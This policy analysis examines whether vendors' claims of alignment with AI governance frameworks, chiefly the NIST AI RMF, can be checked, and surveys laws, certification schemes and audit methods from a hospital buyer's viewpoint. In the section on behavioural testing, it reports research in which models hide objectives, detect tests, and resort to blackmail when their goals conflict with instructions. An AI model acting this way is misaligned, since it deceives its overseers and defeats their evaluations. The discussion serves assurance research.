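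The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff confirm that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD adds that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. Yet on its main page for the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD says organisations can use the reports to "demonstrate their alignment" with the eleven actions. A vendor could quote that phrase accurately, and a buyer who read no further might think the OECD had confirmed the vendor's alignment.

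The OECD may delist an organisation that acts out of line with its report, gives false information or goes more than a year without reporting. The rules do not specify who would check a company's conduct against its report, so the OECD would probably depend on a journalist or a whistleblower. Late reports are easy to spot, and they are common. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had published nothing new by 30 November 2026, more than a year after their last reports. The OECD (2026) also named more than fifty organisations that had pledged to report under version 2.0. Fewer than half, not including Amazon or Mistral AI, had done so by that date.

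Published analyses of the reports disagree more about their usefulness than about what companies wrote. Perset and Fialho Esposito examined 20 submissions for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). The study found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Because nobody had verified the companies' answers, the study is better evidence of their claims than of their practices.

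Bogen and colleagues asked how useful the reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages, were to readers. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Several organisations marked multiple questions as "not applicable", and about a third referred readers to earlier answers instead of answering each question separately. Bogen and colleagues concluded that the freedom that let such different organisations take part also made their reports hard to compare. They recommended defining more clearly who the reports are for and strengthening verification of their contents. Hospitals face a further problem because they are buying a product, and most of the reports describe a company.

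Defenders of the framework can point out that the first round was an experiment and that the OECD has since fixed part of the problem by sorting the questions by role. A vendor of sepsis tools no longer has to work through questions meant for companies that train large models. Further standardisation may meet resistance, though. Bogen and colleagues report that University of Tokyo researchers, who interviewed 11 participating organisations, met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Companies understandably prefer answering questions to having their answers graded, but a hospital choosing among three vendors would find grades much more useful than ungraded answers.

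### Statements with legal consequences

Publishing claims about its practices makes a company easier to hold to account. A customer can write a claim into a contract, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading business claims, can act if the claim is false. Outsiders can also compare the claim with what the company does. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies on their promises to the White House only because the companies had made those promises in public.

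Some legislators have gone further and offered companies a legal reward for following a framework. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A user's risk-management programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework, according to the text on FindLaw. The law also included an affirmative defence, which allowed a company to escape liability if it proved that it had done certain things.

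To use Colorado's defence, a company had to follow a framework and also have discovered and cured the violation itself, through feedback that it encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. The company otherwise had to comply with both the latest version of the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, so claiming alignment with NIST's framework alone would not have been enough. It could substitute another recognised framework if that framework was at least as strict as the law itself, or one that the attorney general had designated. It had to prove all this to the attorney general, and could use the defence only in cases that the attorney general brought.

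It is hard to say what "in compliance with" the NIST AI RMF would have meant, because NIST lets organisations choose which subcategories to use. The attorney general could have settled this by making rules. Even so, the burden of proof would have made the claim more valuable, because a vendor that wanted the defence would have needed records it could show to a sceptical official, which is more than most customers ever see. But customers would have gained little directly, because the vendor would have had to prove its compliance only after something had gone wrong, and only to the attorney general.

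Colorado has since dropped the idea. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) has no affirmative defence and does not mention NIST or ISO. Developers of systems that influence important decisions about people must give the companies that use those systems a description of intended and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Complying with the new law is not a defence under any other law. The law will have little effect on hospitals, because it largely exempts health-care providers, their contractors and devices that the Food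 and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon plays down the loss of the defences in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. That seems fair, since legislators also removed the duty of reasonable care and the risk-management programme, and a company with fewer duties has less need of a defence. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that legislators lost faith in the NIST AI RMF. Still, they asked vendors for particular documents when they rewrote the law, and a list of known limitations is more useful to a buyer than a claim to follow a framework.

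Texas still gives NIST's guidance a legal role, though a smaller one than some summaries suggest. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of the state code that contains the Act, a court may not find a company liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review process. Only the internal review involves NIST, and it counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Because the statute mentions compliance only as a condition on the internal review, its wording does not support Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature*, which presents substantial compliance as enough by itself. A vendor that followed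 the profile but learned of its violation from the attorney general's letter would not have a defence under this clause.

Unlike Colorado's legislature, the Texas Legislature did not specify who must prove compliance. Courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove it, so the company would probably have to prove that it complied. But the Texas law presumes that a company used reasonable care, so the attorney general would have to show otherwise.

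| | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 replacement | Texas, 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance it names | NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | None | NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework |
| Effect of following it | Half of a defence; the company must also find and cure the violation | None | Lets the company rely on an internal review that found the violation |
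| Who must prove it | The company | Does not arise | Not stated; probably the company |

In practice, few vendors of health AI would need the Texas clause. Most of the law's prohibitions for private companies require intent, such as intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent to discriminate. The maker of a sepsis tool that missed more cases among Black patients would not break this law unless the company meant to discriminate.

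Another part of the Texas law is a better example of a self-declaration that a company must live up to. The attorney general must notify a company of a suspected violation and wait 60 days before suing. The company can avoid a lawsuit by curing the violation and sending a written statement that it has done so, has provided supporting documents and has changed its internal policies where necessary. If it breaches that statement, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation. A claim on a trust centre page to be "Aligned with the NIST AI RMF" isn't made to an official or backed with documents, and it carries no such penalty.

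Legal risk can also make claims less informative, because lawyers have reason to soften any sentence that someone could use against the company. Kontent.ai's half-retracted "complies" may be an example. A hospital can avoid this by writing the claim itself. If the draft contract includes a dated list of the subcategories the sepsis tool meets, with the test results for Measure 2.5, the vendor has to sign it or explain which part it can't sign.

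## The case that these claims cannot be checked

A hospital that asks for the records behind an alignment claim assumes that the records could show the claim to be false. Critics of self-declaration doubt this. They think that even with an honest vendor, a diligent buyer and full access to the files, there would often be no way to settle whether "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" is true, because nothing in NIST's text settles what would make it untrue. Their argument has three steps:

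1. Someone can check a claim only if some possible finding would count as failing.
2. Most of the outcomes in the guidance name no threshold, meaning a level that a product or process has to reach.
3. So a vendor can truthfully claim alignment after doing a great deal or almost nothing, and a buyer who confirms the claim still doesn't know which.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes machine-readable permits for high-risk AI, argues that an organisation could comply fully with NIST's framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. It contrasts this with aviation regulators, who "issue airworthiness certificates". The comparison is a little unfair to NIST, which wrote the framework to help organisations manage risk and never offered it as a licence. The criticism is fairer when applied to vendors who put the framework's name on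 a sales page, where buyers may well mistake it for a licence.

### Whether anything would count as failing

A checkable claim must be able to fail, but it can fail without a threshold. Many of NIST's outcomes, including ten of the thirteen subcategories under Measure 2, call for documentation, which either exists or doesn't. If a vendor says it meets Measure 2.10, on privacy risk, but has written nothing about privacy, its claim is false, and a hospital could find that out by asking for the file. The same goes for the list of AI systems that NIST asks for in Govern 1.6.

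Outsiders can also check coverage when a framework contains a fixed list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, tests its own categories against NIST's generative AI profile because the profile has exactly twelve risks. Intellectual property did not fit well. The taxonomy covers leaks of confidential information, but it says that copyright and patent questions are beyond what an audit of a system can measure. It reports the gap instead of claiming a loose match, a policy it calls "named gaps over weak matches". Checking against NIST's list would also catch Akka's count of ten risk domains.

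These checks are useful but, like mapping software, they show only that a file exists or that a topic appears. They also work only on specific claims. A missing privacy file disproves "we meet Measure 2.10" but not "we are aligned with the NIST AI RMF", because NIST lets organisations select subcategories and the vendor can reply that it didn't select Measure 2.10.

### Who sets the threshold

None of the thirteen subcategories under Measure 2 contains a number, which isn't unusual even in binding law. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but legislators did not say how accurate an explanation has to be for that.

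*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) explains that legislators often leave numbers out because thresholds normally belong in the more detailed rules a law refers to. The Americans with Disabilities Act names no web standard, but the rules that implement it require websites to conform to published accessibility guidelines. The Clean Air Act sets no pollutant levels and directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set them. A missing number in a high-level text is therefore a serious problem only if no more detailed document supplies one.

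Several laws require watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated content, to be robust, but don't define how much editing they must survive. Nemecek and colleagues took five outputs each from text, audio, image and video generators, added Google's watermark to the text and Meta's to the rest, and made ordinary edits such as paraphrasing, compressing or speeding up. For text and audio, the detectors found the watermark in 9 of the 10 originals but only 1 of the 20 edited versions. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 edited versions. The samples are tiny, but the gap is so large that more testing would probably not close it. Without an agreed threshold, a company could describe the watermarks in either group as "robust".

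NIST also leaves the numerical limits to someone else, in its case the company making the claim. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook that covers testing, suggests that organisations define acceptable limits for a system's performance, record which metrics they considered and rejected, and justify leaving any risk unmeasured. A vendor that did all this and published it would give hospitals something to check. For example, if the vendor of a sepsis tool stated that detection rates for Black and white patients must not differ by more than five percentage points, a hospital could find that the tool had exceeded that limit.

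The lack of thresholds in NIST's text doesn't make checking impossible. But the vendor could choose its own limit after seeing the results, and NIST doesn't require it to show the limit to anyone. A hospital that wants to rely on that limit should ask when the vendor set it.

Vague words can also work well when somebody has the authority to interpret them. Courts have given "reasonable care" a fairly definite meaning by applying it to drivers over many cases. NIST does not rule on whether a particular company has achieved an outcome, and courts have had little reason to. If a hospital and a vendor disagree about whether the vendor's fairness review was thorough enough to count, each can only cite the same sentence of NIST's guidance in support of its view.

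### How many parts the framework has

Companies don't agree on how many things there are to comply with in the NIST AI RMF. The framework has 72 subcategories, but Nash counted 14 controls for Akka. *NIST AI RMF from Govern to Manage*, a page by the AI governance software company Modulos, gives a count of 105 requirements and, elsewhere, 80 controls. A vendor that says it has "implemented 100% of the NIST AI RMF" could be using any of these counts.

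Totals also differ for ISO/IEC 42001, which auditors certify companies against, so the different totals for the framework are not strong evidence that nobody knows what it requires. Dhiman counts 38 controls in the ISO standard, Nash counts 98, and the software company IIO has mapped 58. Some of the difference probably comes from whether a company also counts the standard's clauses on management, and some from splitting or merging items. Auditors work from the published standard, so they can ignore a company's own total.

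If Akka's number came with a list, the number would matter little, because a customer could see in about an hour which subcategories Akka had merged and which it had left out.

### One subcategory, three vendors

NIST's Measure 2.11 asks that fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented". In a hypothetical example, three vendors sell sepsis tools and each says that it meets Measure 2.11.

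- **Vendor A** has a one-page memo. A product manager looked at the make-up of the training data, judged the risk of bias to be low and filed the memo.
- **Vendor B** ran its tool on the records of 200 past patients at one hospital. Twenty of them were Black patients with sepsis, and the tool detected 18.
- **Vendor C** ran its tool on records from five hospitals, which included 400 Black patients with sepsis. The tool detected 360.

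All three vendors evaluated something and documented the result. A strict reader would object to Vendor A's memo, because NIST says in its introduction to the Measure function that the process "should include rigorous software testing" with measures of uncertainty. But NIST also accepts qualitative methods in the same introduction, and Measure 1.1 allows a company to document that it will not measure some characteristic. NIST also limits Measure 2.11 to fairness and bias "as identified in the map function", so a vendor that identified few fairness problems at that stage has little to evaluate. Vendor A therefore has a case, though a weak one, and nobody has the job of ruling against it.

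A hospital can't use the words "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", or even "we meet Measure 2.11", to tell the three vendors apart. A longer description may not help either. Nash's paragraph on bias testing at Akka, for example, gives no details of the tests, so any of the three could have written it.

Real test results can also be less informative than they look. Vendors B and C can both advertise that their tools detect 90% of sepsis cases in Black patients, though B tested its tool on only 20 cases and C on 400. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true detection rates that fit the result, is about 87% to 93% for C's tool and about 68% to 99% for B's. B's tool might miss one Black patient with sepsis in a hundred, or nearly one in three. A tool with a true detection rate of only 75% would catch at least 18 of 20 cases about one time in eleven.

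The table turns Measure 2.11 into a claim that can fail. Its figures are also invented.

| Element | What the vendor states | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Results for Black, white, Hispanic and Asian adults separately | The vendor leaves out a group or combines two |
| Metric | The share of sepsis cases that the tool detects, and the number of false alarms for each true one | The vendor reports only overall accuracy |
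| Threshold | In every group, the lower end of the 95% interval for detection is at least 80%, with no more than four false alarms for each true one | One group misses either limit |
| Sample | All adult admissions from January to June 2026 at five named hospitals that supplied no training data, with at least 100 sepsis cases in each group | A group has too few cases, or a hospital's records were in the training data |
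| Date | Version 4.2, tested on 1 September 2026 | The vendor has changed the model since |
| Assessor | A named university statistics unit, working directly from the hospitals' records | The vendor's staff picked or removed records |

Vendor B would fail because it tested too few patients. Its tool detected the same share of cases as Vendor C's, but the lower end of its interval is 68%. Vendor C would meet the detection limit for Black patients but would still have to show its false alarms and its results for the other groups. The limit on false alarms matters because a tool that raised the alarm for every patient would detect every case. The vendor would also have to say how it decided which patients had sepsis, since billing codes and doctors' reviews of the notes can give different results.

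Such a claim requires much more evidence than "aligned with". If a tool detects 90% of sepsis cases, a vendor would need about 70 cases in a group to push the lower end of the confidence interval above 80%, and for small groups that may take records from many hospitals. A start-up might reasonably say that it can't afford this yet. It could still report that its tool detected 18 of 20 cases, which would be honest and more useful than the word "aligned".

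NIST supplies only the topic of the rewritten claim and a reference number, which are some help to a hospital comparing vendors. The vendor, or a hospital drafting the contract, has to supply the details that make the claim checkable.

### Scores for the White House pledges

Outsiders can also write the missing criteria and score companies against them. Wang and colleagues did this for the voluntary commitments on AI that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. These commitments are not WHO, NIST or OECD guidance, but they too lack criteria for compliance. For example, companies promised to empower their "trust and safety teams" and to protect children, but the White House did not say what would be enough to keep those promises.

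Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own words, with criteria for each. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for instance, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and left out leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 decisions in all, and the whole group discussed the disagreements.

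The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. No company got a point for helping citizens understand what AI can and cannot do.

The lowest average for any commitment was 17%, for protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who stole them could run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The 17% comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right, because none of the other five companies met all three indicators, so the average could not have been higher than 21%.

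A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They may also have good security reasons not to describe how they protect their weights. So the public can't tell from the score of 17% whether the eleven companies leave their weights unguarded.

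The points are also less informative than they look. Content marking, such as watermarking, had the highest average, 92%, but many companies earned full marks because they make no audio or image models and had nothing to mark. All 16 companies got a point for taking part in a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium that NIST had set up. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. These cases support the critics, because companies can satisfy the same wording with very different conduct, including doing nothing.

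The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their first decisions, roughly midway between perfect agreement and the 50% expected if each had said yes at random about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Two researchers who had worked on the criteria together disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, so a hospital's purchasing team is unlikely to do better with NIST's subcategories.

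More precise questions seem to help scorers agree. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, up from 85.3% the year before. It is easier to judge whether a company has disclosed a particular fact than whether it has empowered a team.

The researchers then sent each company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures for about 19 of the 100 indicators. Some of this may have been new information, published because the researchers asked. But it also suggests that researchers who rely on published documents miss a fair amount, and that Wang and colleagues might have changed some of their zeros to ones if the companies had been able to reply.

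A third study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored the promises themselves, using the documents in which developers of the most advanced models describe how they will handle severe risks. The researchers rated each criterion from 0%, when a company doesn't mention it, to 100%, and scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". The method rewards firm wording, so a company could score well with commitments that it then ignored. The researchers point out that outside audits could hold a company to account even without firm public commitments, because auditors look at what the company does.

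### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

The rewritten claim for Measure 2.11 depends on a test being able to settle it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural testing cannot settle some claims. Behavioural testing means giving a system inputs and judging its outputs. It includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Most evaluation of AI by outsiders is behavioural.

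Seth and Sankarapu's argument concerns claims that something is absent, such as that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive its users. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test record as a model that never had it, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them. This matters more if models can tell when they are being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers, given goals that conflicted with their instructions, resorted to acts such as blackmail and distinguished tests from real use. They call assurance "fragile" when an independent party can't reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim, even if the claim is true.

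Seth and Sankarapu also examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents, and concluded that outside evaluators typically lack the access needed to verify what these ask for. They judged that the OECD's Recommendation on AI could be verified only in part, and only if evaluators got more access than usual. This part of the paper is weaker. They acknowledge that the ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 documents against the original text, not including the OECD's.

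The argument hardly matters for a sepsis alarm. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are sufficient for limits on bias and robustness, and for showing that a system can do something. A program that turns a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results into a risk score has no plausible way to notice a test and behave better during it. If a hospital can't check the vendor's fairness claim, that is because the specification is missing, and the table above would supply it.

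The argument matters more for assistants that run on large general-purpose models, like the note-writing tool that EHRYourWay offers. If a vendor claimed that such an assistant would never mislead a clinician, no set of test conversations could prove it. Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model, though they concede that the methods for this are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. They also want vendors to go beyond asserting alignment with a framework and claim that the model reliably does a stated thing in a stated context, so that an outsider can test the claim on data the outsider controls, against thresholds set beforehand.

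The best reply is that no field proves the absence of danger. Aviation and medical regulators accept evidence that a failure is rare enough, along with a reasoned case that the evidence is sufficient, and the same approach could work for AI. Seth and Sankarapu answer that aircraft and medical devices fail in comparatively well-understood ways, within limits set by physics or chemistry, and that the most advanced AI has no such limits. Their answer is convincing for hidden objectives but much less so for ordinary mistakes, which are most of what a hospital worries about.

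Hospitals can measure ordinary mistakes in real use, where there is no separate test for the model to recognise. If a hospital checks 3,000 randomly chosen notes that the assistant wrote for real patients and finds no invented medication, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one note in a thousand contains one. This bound applies only to the kind of error the reviewers looked for and the version of the assistant they reviewed, and the review would probably miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

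## The case for independent assessment

Few hospitals have the staff to review 3,000 notes for every AI product they buy. Supporters of independent assessment think one competent outsider could do such reviews against public criteria and share the results with every buyer. They can accept most of what critics say about the phrase "aligned with the NIST AI RMF", and they propose writing better criteria and appointing someone to apply them.

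In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote that companies should be responsible for proving that their AI systems perform as claimed. NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, quoted three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which wanted companies to have to "prove their AI offerings are not harmful". The groups objected to relying on companies' good will and to leaving users or underfunded agencies to prove harm.

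The groups asked for more than NTIA did. Nobody can fully prove that a system is harmless, partly because behavioural tests can't establish that something is absent. To prove that a system performs as claimed, a company only needs a precise claim and a fair test of it.

NTIA thought that a voluntary certification scheme, if rigorous and independent enough, could help buyers navigate the market and make vendors compete on trustworthiness. It considered mandatory certification of every AI system impractical. Private bodies run most of the schemes available to hospitals today, and few certify the AI system itself.

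### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known standard that an outsider can certify an AI company against. The company hires a certification body, whose auditors check whether the company runs the management system the standard describes. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, compares the standard to the older ISO standards for quality and information security. It requires procedures for analysing the organisation's context, planning its operations and continually evaluating performance. Saxton (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, paraphrases it as 65 items. The first two require an organisation to understand the issues that affect its AI aims and to identify the interested parties and their requirements. An auditor could check both at the maker of a sepsis tool without running the tool.

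The hospital receives a certificate, which should state which part of the company it covers. The vendor usually keeps the detailed audit findings. The certificate would still settle some of the questions Akka's attestations left open, because an outside auditor would have asked to see the minutes and risk records that Nash only described.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) calls this certification the strongest signal of due diligence now available, but says it supplies none of the technical evidence that the EU's AI Act demands. Cilla Ugarte works for Venturalítica, whose software produces such evidence, so the company gains if buyers agree. The criticism still holds because, as with NIST's framework, a vendor could record that its sepsis tool misses a third of cases, accept the risk and pass.

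### Accreditation in health care

URAC, which accredits organisations from small pharmacies to large insurers, opened the first US accreditation for both users and developers of health AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*. Slides by Griffin (2026), who leads URAC, describe one track for hospitals and insurers that includes clinical oversight and staff training, and another for vendors that includes model risk management and educating users. URAC lists governance, monitoring, quality improvement and transparency among the things it evaluates.

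URAC (2026) announced the first three accredited organisations, Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, on 3 August 2026. By early September it had accredited eight, so buyers of most health AI won't find an accredited vendor yet. Accreditation confirms that a vendor met URAC's standards for process and governance, but URAC states that it "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness".

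The Joint Commission, which sets standards for US hospitals, certifies buyers of healthcare AI. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded to promote responsible AI in health (Joint Commission, 2025). They issued joint guidance that September, and the Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification in June 2026. The certification is for hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Its standards include managing data, reducing risk and bias, and monitoring. It does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*.

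There is good reason to assess the hospital as well as the tool. The Joint Commission (2025) warned that even FDA-approved software can disrupt established work and lead to errors when a hospital installs it. For example, a sepsis alarm that did well in tests is not much use if nurses have learned to ignore it.

The certificate may also change what hospitals ask of vendors. CHAI published playbooks alongside it, and the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that they cover the oversight of outside vendors and are meant for hospitals that want to be certified. Those hospitals have a new reason not to accept a vendor's own statement that it is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF". The partners announced in 2025 that they aimed to bring their guidance to more than 80% of US health-care organisations, so the effect could be large, but the certification is only six months old.

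### Tests of the system itself

The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that companies join as members, comes closer to assessing the product. The Institute says its TrustX scheme has four steps: classify the system's risk, decide which controls it needs, confirm with evidence that the controls exist and work, and issue a badge. The client also gets a score and an evidence dossier, which a hospital should ask for. The Institute promises that regulators will recognise the badge, and a buyer should ask which regulators.

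It also matters whether a badge covers a company or a product. Schwartz, Casovan and Shankar's *Understanding the National Institute of Standards and Technology AI Risk Management Framework* contrasts NIST's framework, which suits any use, with the Institute's earlier certification programme, which measured a product against criteria for its specific use. But the chip-maker AMD recently earned an "Organizational AI Governance Verification Badge", which, judging by its name, covers the company rather than a chip or a model.

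On 10 November 2026 the Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced the TrustX Assurance Lab, an independent, vendor-neutral place to test the controls on autonomous AI. A lab like this would matter more for an agent that orders blood tests by itself than for an alarm that only alerts a nurse. The TrustX lab has been open for less than a month, so it has no track record to judge.

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen, because a model that has trained on the test questions can score well without being good at the task. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit a model (NIST, 2026). NIST then publishes each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty on a leaderboard.

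A sepsis tool could not get a meaningful result from AITE today. It started with three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from a single model, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. But a group of hospitals could offer patient records and a sepsis task if they settled the privacy questions and NIST selected them. They would then get a measurement by a body with no stake in the sale, which vendors rarely supply. NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that results may not carry over to new data and that a score is not an endorsement. A leaderboard also has no pass mark, so the hospitals would still have to decide how many missed cases are too many.

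NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This could help a hospital or its assessor write a sepsis test.

| Scheme | Assessor | What the assessor examines | What a hospital can get | What stays unknown about a sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body hired by the vendor | How the vendor manages AI | Certificate and its scope | How many cases it misses |
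| URAC, developer track | URAC | The vendor's processes and governance | Accredited status | Whether it is safe or effective |
| Joint Commission | Joint Commission | The hospital's own use of AI | Its own certificate | How this tool compares with others |
| TrustX | Responsible AI Institute | Controls on a given system | Badge, score and perhaps the dossier | Its accuracy, unless the dossier includes tests |
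| AITE | NIST | A model's output on unseen data | Public scores with uncertainty | Everything, until NIST has a sepsis test |

### Evidence that software can read

An assessor's verdict is more useful if others can inspect the evidence behind it. Cybersecurity has a format for this, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). NIST developed it, and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, requires it. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose using OSCAL for AI. An assessment would go through six kinds of file:

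1. A **catalogue** lists possible controls, such as a limit on bias.
2. A **profile** selects the controls that apply to one kind of system.
3. A **component definition** describes how the product implements them.
4. An **assessment plan** sets out what to test, when, and against which criteria.
5. The **assessment results** record each measured value, the time, and whether the control passed.
6. A **plan of action** lists the failures that somebody still has to fix.

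OSCAL had no fields for some information that matters in AI, so Cilla Ugarte and colleagues defined 16 more. One records the numerical threshold and another the justification for it, such as a WHO guideline or a rule from US employment law. If a vendor withheld either, as NIST's framework allows, the field would be visibly empty.

Researchers tried the format on a credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. A compliance officer writes the limits in a file, and the software checks the data before training and the model afterwards. Four of the five checks passed, including accuracy, at 79.5% against a minimum of 70%. The age check failed. It divides one age group's rate of positive outcomes by another's, so 1 means equal rates, and the result was 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. The software recorded the failure as a risk and opened an item in the plan of action.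 The item stayed open because the researchers then reduced the gap between men and women but not the one between age groups. A buyer who received the files would learn about a specific unsolved problem. No vendor's alignment claim in health care has disclosed one so far.

The example also shows why an outsider should read the files. The gender check passed narrowly, at 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80. But Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also report separate rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and the ratio of those is 0.787, which would have failed. The 0.818 and 0.787 may come from different parts of the data. An assessor could find out in minutes, but a buyer who saw only the word "pass" would not know about the discrepancy.

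OSCAL doesn't make the assessment independent, because the company still writes the limits and runs the checks. In the example, somebody chose a much looser limit for age than for gender. But the software records a hash of the data and of the trained model, which is a short code that changes if the file changes, so an assessor can later confirm that the files are the same.

Vendors would also have to agree on a format. Mavračić proposes a different one, Policy Cards, which lists what an AI agent may and may not do and links the rules to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Its checking software rejects a card with no such links, but can't determine whether a rule fulfils the clause it cites. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues note that commercial platforms, including Modulos, each produce evidence in their own form.

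### Tests in sealed hardware

An outside test of a proprietary model often stalls because neither side trusts the other. The vendor doesn't want to hand over its model, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test, because the vendor could train on it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't look inside or interfere. Their method works like this:

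1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The sealed environment starts up from published software, and the hardware signs a statement of exactly what is running. The vendor and the auditor check that statement before they send anything.
3. The vendor sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted. Neither can read the other's material.
4. The environment runs the test and publishes one overall result in a public log. A signed statement ties the result to hashes of the model, the code and the data.
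5. When a customer uses the model later, it runs in another sealed environment, which compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with signed proof that the tested model produced it.

The last step stops a vendor from having one version assessed and selling another, which the other schemes do not prevent. A hospital could also prove which version was running when an alarm failed to go off.

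Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in a sealed environment on Amazon's cloud, using a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It worked, but it processed only about 2 tokens (pieces of words) a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. By their own prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype and $0.12 on a graphics processor, a difference of about 48 times. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without the sealed environment. They expect hardware that combines graphics processors with the same protection to reduce the overhead to around five times.

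The model also had to be compressed to fit on one protected graphics processor, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for a less compressed version. The largest models would not fit on one such processor. These limits matter little for a sepsis alarm, because an ordinary processor can calculate a score from a few dozen numbers almost instantly. Simple medical tools may therefore be a better first use than the chatbots the method was tested on.

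Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems. Vendors could run the test on several makers' hardware so that customers can choose which to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model. Customers also have to trust that the hidden test was a good one, because an auditor who picked 50 easy patients would produce an authentic but useless result.

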